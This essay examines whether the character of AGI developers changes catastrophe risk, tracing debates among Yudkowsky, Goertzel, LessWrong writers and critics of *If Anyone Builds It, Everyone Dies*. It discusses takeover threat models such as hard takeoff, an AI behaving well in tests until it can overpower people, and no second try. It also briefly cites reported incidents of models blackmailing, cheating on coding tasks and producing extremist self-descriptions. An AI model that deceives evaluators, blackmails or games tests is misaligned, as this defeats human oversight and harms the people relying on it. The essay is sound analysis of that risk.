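# Does it matter who builds artificial general intelligence? Developers' character, overconfidence and technical risk

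## What is being asked, and where the question came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is one that far exceeds them. Since around 2000, some people who expect such systems have feared that the first one could end human life, and they have disagreed about how much the risk depends on who builds it. Suppose a modest, honest and careful team launches an AGI in one world, and a vain and reckless team launches one in another. How much safer is the first world? Some answer that it is hardly safer, because neither team knows how to make an AGI safe. Others think vanity and recklessness would be a large part of the cause if an AGI went wrong.

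Developers still face the question. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, and they complained that their critics had no standard argument that anyone could reply to. The criticism they report is directed at their work, and people disagree about whether it would be weaker if the founders were wiser.

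### Why a first failure might be the last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist whose writing set off much of the argument, described AGI as the emerging term for "real" AI, as distinct from programs that can beat people at chess but do little else. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend. Early writers called the aim "Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. If the builders mean harm, a system can be aligned without being Friendly, as a weapon that obeys a tyrant would be.

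The main worry was always that a machine might harm people without malice. In September 2000, Jon Reeves asked on Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, what motive a superintelligence could have for exterminating several billion people. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that it would have none, but that it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and use them for spare parts.

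An AI can also behave well for a long time while it pursues the wrong goal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested in 2003 that designers give an AI the goal of producing expressions of happiness in human faces, voices and body language, which experts in human behaviour would teach it to recognise. Yudkowsky replied, in a passage Hibbard (2003) quoted in a post of 30 May, that quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would also satisfy this goal. The system would do well in tests as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight, but those results would not show how it would behave once it was strong enough to win.

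Engineers can usually find and fix a fault in ordinary software, but the fear is that an AI would improve too quickly for them to do so. An AI that is good at designing AI might improve itself repeatedly and pass the human level very quickly by human standards. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AGI system named Novamente, thought that this possibility divided the disputants more than anything else. In a post that Hibbard (2003) quoted on 26 May, he distinguished people who found such a "hard takeoff" reasonably likely from those who expected a "soft takeoff", a gradual approach to true AI. The first bad failure after a soft takeoff may be small enough to learn from, but after a hard takeoff it may kill everyone. In a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, likened the task to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who would later co-found the AI company Anthropic,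 doubted that this was the right framework.

### The lists, the Institute and the early quarrels

Much of the early argument took place on two e-mail lists, first Extropians and then SL4, which was named after "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a view of the future is. Several SL4 members belonged to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 around his work and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described its mission as lowering the risks from AI that far exceeds human abilities. By May 2004 the Institute had an executive director, an advocacy director and donors, according to *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the first bulletin it posted to SL4. From 2009 the discussion moved to LessWrong, a group blog about rationality that Yudkowsky started.

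The opponents knew each other well. Goertzel supplied a blurb for *Creating Friendly AI*. In an October 2010 essay on the website of the IEET, a futurist think tank, he recalled that the Institute and his own company had jointly provided seed money for his OpenCog project in 2008. Accusations of arrogance went in several directions, and Hibbard accused the Institute itself of contempt for the democratic process in his *SIAI critique* (2003).

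Trust was a topic even before the Institute existed. On 25 March 1999 Lee Daniel Crocker asked, with a smiley, whether he was on both of Yudkowsky's lists, one of sane people and one of dangerous people. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he was only on the sane list. He saw "no reason to trust us less" because neither of them would do anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the same truth whatever ideas they had started from. Others on the Extropians mailing list were less sure. In September 2000 Yudkowsky compared himself and an ally to physicists sent back among fourteenth-century alchemists. Leitl (2000) answered with a line of "blah" and complained that he had offered technical criticism and received allusions in return. A week later Brian Atkins, of the Institute, defended its method without discussing its developers' temperament. Atkins (2000) called the Institute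 "the least of your worries" because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, in which software improves by random variation and selection.

The fullest exchange on a developer's fitness dates from 29 December 2004. Justin Corwin, who worked at A2I2, a small AGI company, had posted an essay to SL4 on how to tell investors what AI would be worth, titled *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected a series of plateaus, beginning with low animal intelligence, during which firms could sell machine decision-making. Yudkowsky (2004), replying under the same title, pointed out that Corwin had not mentioned self-improvement. He argued that the profitable decade would never happen if an AI became able to improve itself before the plateaus were over, or if it earned a billion dollars and the directors bought it a new supercomputer.

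Yudkowsky also thought the omission came about because a person who argues with venture capitalists all day comes to think about their questions, and they do not ask about human survival. Corwin had written that safety concerns must be kept apart from this kind of planning, and Yudkowsky asked why anyone should then help him. Corwin had also written that safety informed his interest in AI "secondarily". Yudkowsky replied, "SECONDARILY informed? What in Belldandy's name is your PRIMARY concern?"

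Corwin's own words, which the message quotes at length, support part of this. He did put safety to one side. The further charge, that he already knew his essay was indefensible and was hurrying past the fact, is a guess about a man's mind from his prose. Yudkowsky's message also cuts both ways on the larger question. His account of how investors bend a founder's thinking is a mechanism by which motives could make an accident more likely. Yet he told Corwin that being the best project counts for nothing, because "you have to be adequate, which is much harder", and adequacy is a property of the design. A nicer team with an inadequate design still fails. (Readers on the lookout for arrogance will notice that he also asked whether he was the only "AI wannabe" who knew that one must prepare or die.)

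The list returned to the subject in September 2005, in a discussion of team size. Michael Wilson expected the first AGI to come from "one mad genius", with helpers at most, because he thought the design was too hard to explain and could not be divided into parts for people to work on separately. Corwin (2005) disagreed in a post of 7 September. He pointed out that Google's founders had not themselves designed the file system or the computing clusters on which Google's success depended, and argued that a single person is "too prone to conceptual mistakes and self induced theory blocks". If Wilson was right, one person's blind spots would be built into the machine, whereas on Corwin's view colleagues could catch them, and the group's culture would matter as much as its leader's temperament.

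### Four things called character

These quarrels ran together four qualities that a builder can have or lack separately.

- Values are what the builder wants to bring about. When Corwin ranked safety among his secondary reasons for working on AI, it was his values that alarmed Yudkowsky.
- Honesty is telling others what one believes, including what they would rather not hear. In the same essay Corwin refused to invent lucrative products for investors because it "would be intellectually dishonest", and Yudkowsky commended him for it.
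- Maturity is a matter of temperament: patience, and the ability to live with criticism and worry. *Creating Friendly AI* asked for programmers who would keep a "professionally paranoid awareness of the risks" even when all the evidence so far was reassuring.
- Calibration is the match between confidence and fact, and overconfidence is its most familiar failure. Goertzel showed concern for calibration in a post that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted on SL4, where he warned that everybody's intuitions about the stability of an AI's goals were very probably wrong.

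A person can score well on one of these qualities and badly on another. A sincere builder may be wildly overconfident, and a well-calibrated one may want terrible things. The same person may also show a quality on one subject and lack it on another. In a discussion on the blog *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), one participant alleged that Goertzel and another AGI developer, Peter Voss, had been visibly miscalibrated for years about how soon AGI would be practicable. The allegation comes from an opponent and concerns dates, whereas Goertzel's 2002 warning concerned goals. "Does character matter?" is therefore at least four questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

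### Three claims that sound alike

People who play down character are at the very least claiming that good intentions are not enough. Few people on any side deny this. Hibbard wanted people to be happy, but if Yudkowsky's reading of his proposal is right, the result would have been a universe of mannequins. The claim leaves open whether better intentions or better judgement would help somewhat.

The independence claim goes much further. It is that once a team launches an AGI, the chance of catastrophe depends little on the team's character:

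P(catastrophe | launch, character) ≈ P(catastrophe | launch)

P means probability, the vertical bar means "given", and the wavy sign means "is about equal to". The left side is the chance of catastrophe given a launch and what the launching team is like. The right side is the chance given the launch alone. If the two are nearly equal, learning that the team is humble or vain should hardly change anyone's estimate.

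Yudkowsky spent part of his 2004 message on how people misunderstand the word "given". If a coin may be biased to land heads 90% of the time, the chance of three heads in a row, given the bias, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. People go wrong by counting their doubt about the bias again at every toss. If there is a 60% chance that the coin is biased, and it is otherwise fair, the overall chance of three heads is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.125, or about 49%. Someone who multiplies by 0.6 for every toss gets about 16%. Doubt about whether anyone will launch an AGI should likewise be counted once, in the probability of a launch, and not in an estimate of what follows from one.

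The formula does not specify who launches. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of launches end in catastrophe whoever is in charge. A team with a 20% chance of launching then creates an 18% risk of catastrophe, and a team with an 80% chance creates a 72% risk. Developers' character could therefore make catastrophe four times as likely, solely by affecting the decision to launch, and the formula would still be exactly true.

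What counts as "about equal" also depends on whether one compares the chances of catastrophe or of survival. If a reckless team's launch has a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe and a careful team's has a 90% chance, the risks differ by only five percentage points, but the chance of survival is twice as high with the careful team. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless may care a great deal about that doubling.

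The formula would also hold if every launch were safe, so it is not pessimistic in itself. Yudkowsky made an optimistic independence claim in 1999, when he assured readers that enough superintelligence would lead to the same truth from any starting point. By September 2000 he was warning that a superintelligence might use people for spare parts. He recounts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that in late 2002 he looked back on his 1997 AI proposals and saw them as a folly. *Creating Friendly AI* contains a more demanding version of the optimistic claim, as an ideal that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong.

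Yudkowsky did not treat all builders as interchangeable in later years either. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a discussion with a grant-maker, he said that only a project with far more concern for safety than the existing ones could be helped. This suggests that differences between teams hardly matter below some threshold of concern for safety but might matter a lot above it.

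The remaining claim is that an arguer's character has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Tallinn reported to GiveWell that Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google, had told fellow developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This is logically correct, and it applies equally to a developer who argues that a system is safe, but it assumes that the listener can check the reasoning. Metaqualia (2004), a pseudonymous member of SL4, asked why talk of Friendliness had to carry the label "beyond human comprehension". The complaint had practical importance, because a listener who cannot follow an argument has to decide whether to trust the speaker, and then character is evidence. An arguer's manner can also do harm when the argument is good. The LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* accused Yudkowsky of increasing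 existential risk through claims about himself that made the whole subject less credible. Whether or not that is fair, the accusation concerns the effects of his claims, not the soundness of his argument. Someone can consistently hold that Yudkowsky's manners are irrelevant to his reasoning and that a developer's recklessness is highly relevant to the risk of an accident.

### Four positions

The first position is that, with present understanding, an AGI is likely to end in catastrophe whoever launches it. The second is that arrogance, immaturity and dishonesty raise the risk, because people with those faults miss warnings, hide problems or launch when others would wait. The third is that competition matters more than character, because it pushes decent and reckless developers towards the same choices. The fourth is that the builders' values determine what an obedient AI does. The economist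 Bryan Caplan made a similar point on Econlib in 2016, writing that dangerous AIs are plausible mainly because many governments will create them on purpose.

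## The view that the danger lies in the project

Yudkowsky came to the independence claim through a mistake of his own. From 1997 he planned to build an AGI, still trusting that enough intelligence would put right its makers' errors. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is his account of how long that confidence survived bad news. He came to accept that nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules, could wipe out humanity. He still thought that a superintelligence, if people lived to see one, would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". By 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI and had carried on anyway. He compares himself at that stage to a teenager who does not bother with a seat belt, and who would admit that car accidents kill people but does not quite believe that one could kill him. (Yudkowsky adds that he always wore his own.)

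In late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. He had no code ready to run, and he thought it would be self-flattering to say that he had almost destroyed the world. But he also refused to excuse himself by saying that he had never come close, because he had fully intended to build the system and switch it on.

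He concluded that a builder's merits offer no protection. He had been a nice person, had followed the rules of science, and had even argued carefully for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, but the program would have done the same thing regardless. He also stopped measuring himself against rivals: "I was not being graded on a curve." Grading on a curve gives someone the top mark however badly the class does, but an AGI may have to meet a fixed standard that no existing team can meet. His later remark to Corwin that a project has to be adequate rests on this idea.

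A commenter, Cormac, asked how far such gross failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking, and said that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted one. The question is fair, since a man who was sure and wrong in 1997 could be sure and wrong again in 2008. But his later certainty required him to know much less. He had adopted the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe", which a person can follow without knowing where the dangers are. The independence claim goes further and needs an argument, because it implies that nearly every team that does proceed will run into those dangers.

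### Goertzel asks for the argument

Goertzel could not find one. In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and had yet to see a clear logical case. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the belief that anyone who advances towards AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Since nobody had set out the reasoning, he reconstructed it himself, and the full text on the IEET website gives four premises:

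1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything but a provably Friendly design would very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

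Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible and doubted the others. When he posted about OpenCog, commenters told him they hoped the project would fail so that he would not kill everybody, and one likened going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. He answered that people who avoided building beneficial AGI for speculative reasons were killing his grandmother, because such an AGI might have cured her.

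The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said he shared this complaint in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange of letters published in early 2012. He wrote that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but that no one had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. This was a considerable admission from an organisation devoted to rationality, although it concerned the literature and not the truth of the idea. A commenter below the dialogue found the fuss strange and summarised the case in four sentences. The commenter argued that a hard takeoff would make the AI enormously powerful and that its goals would become fixed along the way. The results would be horrible unless those goals included everything people care about, and an AI would not arrive at such goals by itself.

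None of these versions discusses the builders much. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, does so directly. One page answers the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, beginning with "No." It claims that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence, how well they mean, or how careful they say they are. The book's thesis, quoted in full in a LessWrong post called *IABIED Book Review*, covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that uses anything like current techniques and current understanding. It would therefore not cover a team with much better methods.

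Much of this argument predates the systems it now describes. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for Asterisk, dated the basic story mostly to blogs and mailing lists between 2005 and 2008. The argument rests on the claims that few goals are acceptable, that developers' goodwill does not determine which goals a system acquires, that nobody understands the methods well enough for care to help, and that a failure cannot be corrected afterwards.

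### Few goals are acceptable

Yudkowsky recalls trying to explain to other developers "the smallness of the target in the search space", and being told that he could not be sure they would not win the lottery. The search space is every goal an AI might end up with. Most of those goals have nothing to do with people, but almost any of them would give a very capable system a use for the matter people are made of.

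Readers of Goertzel's essay on LessWrong argued over whether such an AI might prefer to trade. The law of comparative advantage implies that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. One reader answered that the law explains why trading with someone is better than ignoring them, but that an AI could also turn its trading partner into something more useful.

Goertzel objected to a different part of the argument. He told Muehlhauser about a class he had taught at Rutgers University in 2010, where Anna Salamon of the Institute said, in his paraphrase, that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind was unlikely to be Friendly. He replied that "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He planned to give an AGI goals that looked Friendly and a roughly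 human-like architecture, and then to raise it with care. By his account, the only one given here, she then retreated to saying that the risk was not zero.

His reply is correct but incomplete. The size of a target determines the odds of hitting it only if the throw is blind. Most darts hit the dartboard even though it takes up very little of a pub wall. The small target shows that somebody has to aim, so the argument depends on whether builders can.

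Goertzel also doubted that the target was so small. Human values already take many forms and have changed a good deal, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings, although he was not very certain. In 2012 he said that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standards of someone who wanted something else, and that a machine with that goal was unlikely to give it up. Goertzel conceded that he had no rigorous argument, but pointed out that the Institute had none either.

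But if he was right that intelligence tends towards decency, a careless team's AGI would become decent too. This objection is a reason to think AGI is safer, not that the builders' character matters more. It also revives something like Yudkowsky's optimism of the 1990s.

### Goodwill does not choose the goals

The If Anyone Builds It supplement says, "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Developers train present neural networks by gradient descent rather than by writing goals into them. A program measures how far the network's output falls short of some standard, works out how each of the network's numerical settings contributed to the shortfall, and adjusts every setting slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions, the network does well on the training tasks. Several different goals might lead it to do equally well on them, and the builders'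 private hopes do not affect which one it has.

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote from the book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish four things: what programmers and executives imagine they are commanding, what the AI is actually trained to do, the motives that develop inside it, and how it acts on those motives once it has more power. Developers' goodwill enters only at the first stage, and something can go wrong between each stage and the next. Their main analogy is evolution. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrased it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, it would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, and it is similarly hard to predict from an AI's training what it will want later.

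Barnett and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in the answer, think the analogy with evolution fails and conclude that "you do get what you train for." Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little compared with what a brain stores and nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every setting in the network. They think this makes training more like human learning, where results are fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it as well.

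This is a good objection to the evolutionary analogy, and it suggests that the link between training and motives is closer than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. It gives less reason to trust the other two links. Developers can still train for something other than what they meant, as Hibbard would have done with his smiling faces. And the person who condemns interest still lives in much the same world that taught him to condemn it, whereas the worry is about a system that gains powers it never had in training.

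The two sides also interpret the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and they attribute them to alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is recognisably human and rare, and they may well be right. But whether the drives are human or alien hardly matters to the question of who builds AGI, because the developers presumably wanted none of this behaviour and got it anyway. That is decent evidence that models do not automatically behave as their developers intend. It does little to show that effort cannot bring their behaviour closer to those intentions, since the same critics can point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found problems and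 patched them.

Yudkowsky and Soares discount AI systems' friendly behaviour in general, because developers trained the systems repeatedly until they talked that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody. But we trust the co-worker partly because we know a great deal about other people, and the dispute is about how far that knowledge applies to AI systems.

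The argument depends more on this disagreement than on any other point. If builders do get what they train for, then it matters what they choose to train for and how thoroughly they check, and the independence claim becomes very hard to defend.

### Care needs something to aim at

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI has no manual for a careful developer to follow. They say its engineers are in a worse position than the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected safety rules for a reactor that physicists understood. Nobody has a comparable understanding of what goes on inside an AI or of which arrangements would make it go wrong.

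Some of the builders agree with much of this. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and expects AI systems to get much better, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand." This admission is weaker than the book's claim. The supplement describes researchers as "flying blind" with almost no chance of success, but people often manage things that they do not fully understand.

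A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* gave the overflow error as an example of the mistakes that worry people. In an overflow error, a number grows too large for the space a program allots to it and turns into a different number. Such an error might raise the value that an AI places on cheesecake from a thousandth to 10<sup>50</sup>, and an honest team could make it as easily as a dishonest one. But programmers know how to prevent overflow errors, and a patient team will prevent more of them than a slapdash team. Care therefore helps where methods exist, so the independence claim holds only if the fatal faults are ones that nobody yet knows how to look for.

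Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) describes how such a fault might arise. An AI whose makers had only shallow insight would improve itself haphazardly, and some of the changes might shift its values. It would then become clever enough to preserve whatever values it had by that time. Yudkowsky wanted a design whose values could survive a billion successive rewrites, and he did not think testing could guarantee that the builders had given the AI the right values in the first place.

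Goertzel thought this demand was impossible to meet. A proof about a program rests on assumptions about the physical world, which physicists keep revising. Nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like safety into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He said his own design, GOLEM, might be a path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

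In the IEET essay, he proposed learning by building. Developers would make artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics along with their thinking, and work towards a theory. People would then decide together whether to continue, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had made a related point in 2008, arguing that someone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. Judging by a reply addressed to him, the commenter was Shane Legg, who would soon co-found the AI company DeepMind.

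I think it is hard to deny that some understanding comes only from working systems.

Goertzel's plan, though, is safe only if the early systems stay weak while people study them, and that depends on how much warning a failure gives.

### No second try

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI cannot kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Whatever keeps the AI safe must be in place before that change and must work the first time. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with space probes. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests, and the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, seems to have met something they had not anticipated. Rocket engineers also have a precise science to work from, which AI developers lack.

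Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe problems and fix them. The book responds to the possibility of slow progress by comparing AI to dragons, which will roast their captors once they mature, whether they grew up quickly or slowly. The critics reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows this about them.

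A gradual rise in AI capability gives builders more practice, but only with systems that could not have defeated humanity. The disagreement is about how much of what they learn would apply to systems that could, and the examples of Microsoft and the dragons don't resolve it.

The speed of takeoff was already in dispute in 2008, when Yudkowsky maintained that his argument would hold even if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep the secret that long. Goertzel expected a fairly gradual path to a system that had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and a hard takeoff only after that.

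If the gradualists are right, developers' character matters a good deal, because repeated attempts help only a team that notices its failures, admits them and changes course.

### How sure can anyone be?

Even someone who finds all four claims plausible may hesitate to call the outcome nearly certain. The philosopher William MacAskill raised this doubt in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. MacAskill considered the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and had put his own figure at 1–10%. He asked how anyone could be so confident that current safety work, even with help from AI systems close to AGI, would not be enough. Another commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident that it would be enough.

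That is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish near-certain doom. Bensinger had argued that nobody could be more than 90% sure that all the optimistic assumptions held, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book's claim is much stronger than that. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, agreed, and thought the book stressed its strong claim at the expense of weaker ones that mattered more for decisions. The title of Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) expresses a similar view.

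The overall level of risk limits how much the risk can differ between builders. Suppose half of all launches come from careful teams and half from careless ones. If the average risk is 98%, the careful teams' risk is at least 96%, even if every careless launch is fatal. If the average is 20%, the careful teams might run a 2% risk and the careless ones 38%. The book's near-certainty therefore leaves very little room for a difference between builders. MacAskill's range leaves more, but it does not show that a difference exists.

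### Saying "I'm not ready"

The independence claim is about what happens after a launch. Yudkowsky's 2008 remedy applied before the launch and required an unusual sort of person. He wrote that the only thing that could have saved him in his earlier ignorance was to stop and say that he did not know how to do this yet. AGI researchers found this very hard to say. Their audiences wanted code, or at least a plan to write some once funded, and anyone who admitted to being unready lost status "like a depleted uranium balloon". Founders who had promised investors a return within five years had even more reason to keep quiet.

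He also suspected that developers vividly feared a rival's success while their own fatal mistake never seemed quite real to them, though he warned that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he called good intentions common and easy to have. He distinguished the researchers he approved of by how well they understood that a single misstep could be fatal, and by whether they could tell a strong assurance from a weak one.

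So Yudkowsky dismissed one part of developers' character but relied heavily on others. He thought kind values would not save anybody, but calibration might, along with enough maturity to accept looking like a failure. These qualities affect the decision to launch, so he could value them without giving up the independence claim. His preferred design also required some self-denial, because the "good guys" were to have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than give it their personal values, however excellent.

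However, one cautious team cannot make the others wait. Legg warned in his comment that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it beforehand would probably not be first. The reply was that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both can be true, in which case the cautious team avoids creating the danger itself but does not stop another team from creating it.

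Yudkowsky's hopes for such a team later faded. On 1 April 2022, as Kraus recounts, he announced in an ostensible April Fool's joke that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". With the last phrase he was judging people as much as the technical problem. By 2025 he and Soares were looking to governments, and according to the supplement, the main obstacle to stopping is world leaders' failure to see the danger.

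If governments stopped every project, a developer's willingness to stop would matter much less. Until then, much depends on people like Goertzel, who told Muehlhauser that he would give up his work if someone offered a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. He added that if it came down to his intuition against somebody else's, he would probably follow his own, "because I'm a fairly stubborn maverick kind of guy".

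## The view that arrogance and immaturity raise the risk

Goertzel's stubbornness is the sort of trait that worries people who think character matters, even in a builder who means well. A builder who is too vain to accept objections or too impatient to accept delays may carry on with technical errors that a calmer person would have corrected. If that is right, bad temperament is one cause of bad engineering, and the two aren't rival explanations of an accident.

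In 2010 LessWrong readers argued about this at length. The person under discussion was Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning other people about AGI.

### A quarrel over self-importance

That August a member who wrote as multifoliaterose published *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010). He began by discussing an essay in which Yudkowsky had told readers not to take pride in confessing their biases, because people who are proud of knowing their faults have less reason to get rid of them. Multifoliaterose thought this was bad advice. He argued that people fit new facts into whatever story flatters them most, so they tend to reject evidence that they have failed. Someone who is proud of doubting himself can take comfort in that pride when he meets such evidence, which makes it easier to accept. He wrote partly from experience, since in high school he had believed that God had planned for him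 to save the human race.

Multifoliaterose then alleged, on thin evidence, that Yudkowsky seemed to think himself at least nearly the most important person in human history. Another reader, JRMayne, had read this claim into Yudkowsky's remarks, and Yudkowsky had replied without disputing it. Multifoliaterose asked for a disclaimer, got no answer, and took the silence as confirmation. A commenter, Airedale, who was a donor to the Institute and a former visiting fellow, pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky had expressed doubts about his own abilities. Multifoliaterose added a note saying that he found this reassuring and was now much less confident of the allegation.

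He left in a harsher sentence, in which he claimed that anyone who held such a belief without having visibly changed humanity's fate was suffering from "extreme delusions of grandeur". He made this diagnosis from a distance, and he admitted that the problem might only be public relations. A month later, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he called his posts sincere but in a sense a failure. In 2014 he added that his criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

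The harms these critics predicted deserve more attention than their diagnosis. Multifoliaterose suggested in the comments that the taboo against boasting may be useful even when the boast is true, because people who think very highly of themselves become overconfident, reject criticism too soon and so misjudge their chance of success. He also wanted the Institute to work with existing research institutions instead of attempting Friendly AI by itself. A commenter who agreed compared this to getting a couch down the stairs, which one person has almost no chance of doing alone but two friends can probably manage. JRMayne was more concerned about credibility. He thought clever, rich and well-connected people who heard Yudkowsky's claims would conclude the whole effort was worthless.

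Another commenter compared the situation to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the hobbit Frodo must carry a ring to the place where it can be destroyed. If Frodo believed he could beat the enemy's riders in hand-to-hand combat, he would lose the ring and the chance to give it to someone better. It would be even worse if he irritated his companions until they all went home.

Yudkowsky found some humour in being told that it would be terrible if he were deluded about his own importance, because he might then destroy the world. An unimportant man with grand ideas about himself does little harm, and a reader called cousin_it asked what difference it would make if Yudkowsky became a kook, since AI already had plenty. The argument about temperament therefore applies mainly to people with enough talent, money or followers to do damage, whether or not their work is as valuable as they think.

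One reader defended Yudkowsky's outward confidence, arguing that someone who needs donors to fund an unfamiliar idea can't advertise his doubts and would waste energy dwelling on them. Another replied that displaying confidence also makes it easy to overestimate one's chances of being right. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about Corwin when he blamed Corwin's investors for narrowing what Corwin thought about.

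### Claims about the world and claims about the person

A commenter on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* thought its author had lumped several questions together, and listed them separately. The world is in danger, Friendly AI is possible, and creating it would help to save the world. A certain person's work contributes to Friendly AI, while most people's work does nothing significant to save the world. If all of this is true, then the person's work really is more important than most people's, and he is not deluded to think so. Only one of the premises, that his work contributes, is about him. Something wrong with him could make that premise false, but it could not make the world safe or Friendly AI impossible. (The commenter did think Yudkowsky was overconfident about his technical contribution, though less so than multifoliaterose had suggested.)

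This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because a conceited man announced it. It does not address the fear of accidents, because an accident would come from the man's work. A builder who is wrong about his own contribution may help to produce an AGI that isn't Friendly, which would be worse than contributing nothing.

Yudkowsky attacked the rule on which the diagnosis depended. Multifoliaterose had written that no human, however talented, could have good reason to believe himself the most important person in history before he had visibly altered humanity's fate. Yudkowsky thought that Friendly AI required a theory of how an AI should reason about modifying itself, and that practically nobody was working on one. Anyone who knew both things would have to conclude that the few people working on it were extraordinarily important. Under that rule, nobody could have good reason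 to conclude this, so nobody could know that the theory was essential. Yudkowsky considered it absurd to settle a technical question about AI by examining people's psychology. He said his policy was to think about Friendly AI itself and not to worry about how important that made him.

His argument defeats the rule if the rule has no exceptions. A commenter called khafra proposed a weaker version: people who believe such things about themselves, and have nothing visible to show for it, are usually wrong. The belief is then evidence against the person, possibly strong evidence, but other facts may outweigh it. His argument does not defeat this version, which is also much less damning. Khafra thought it an open question whether other facts outweighed the belief in Yudkowsky's case.

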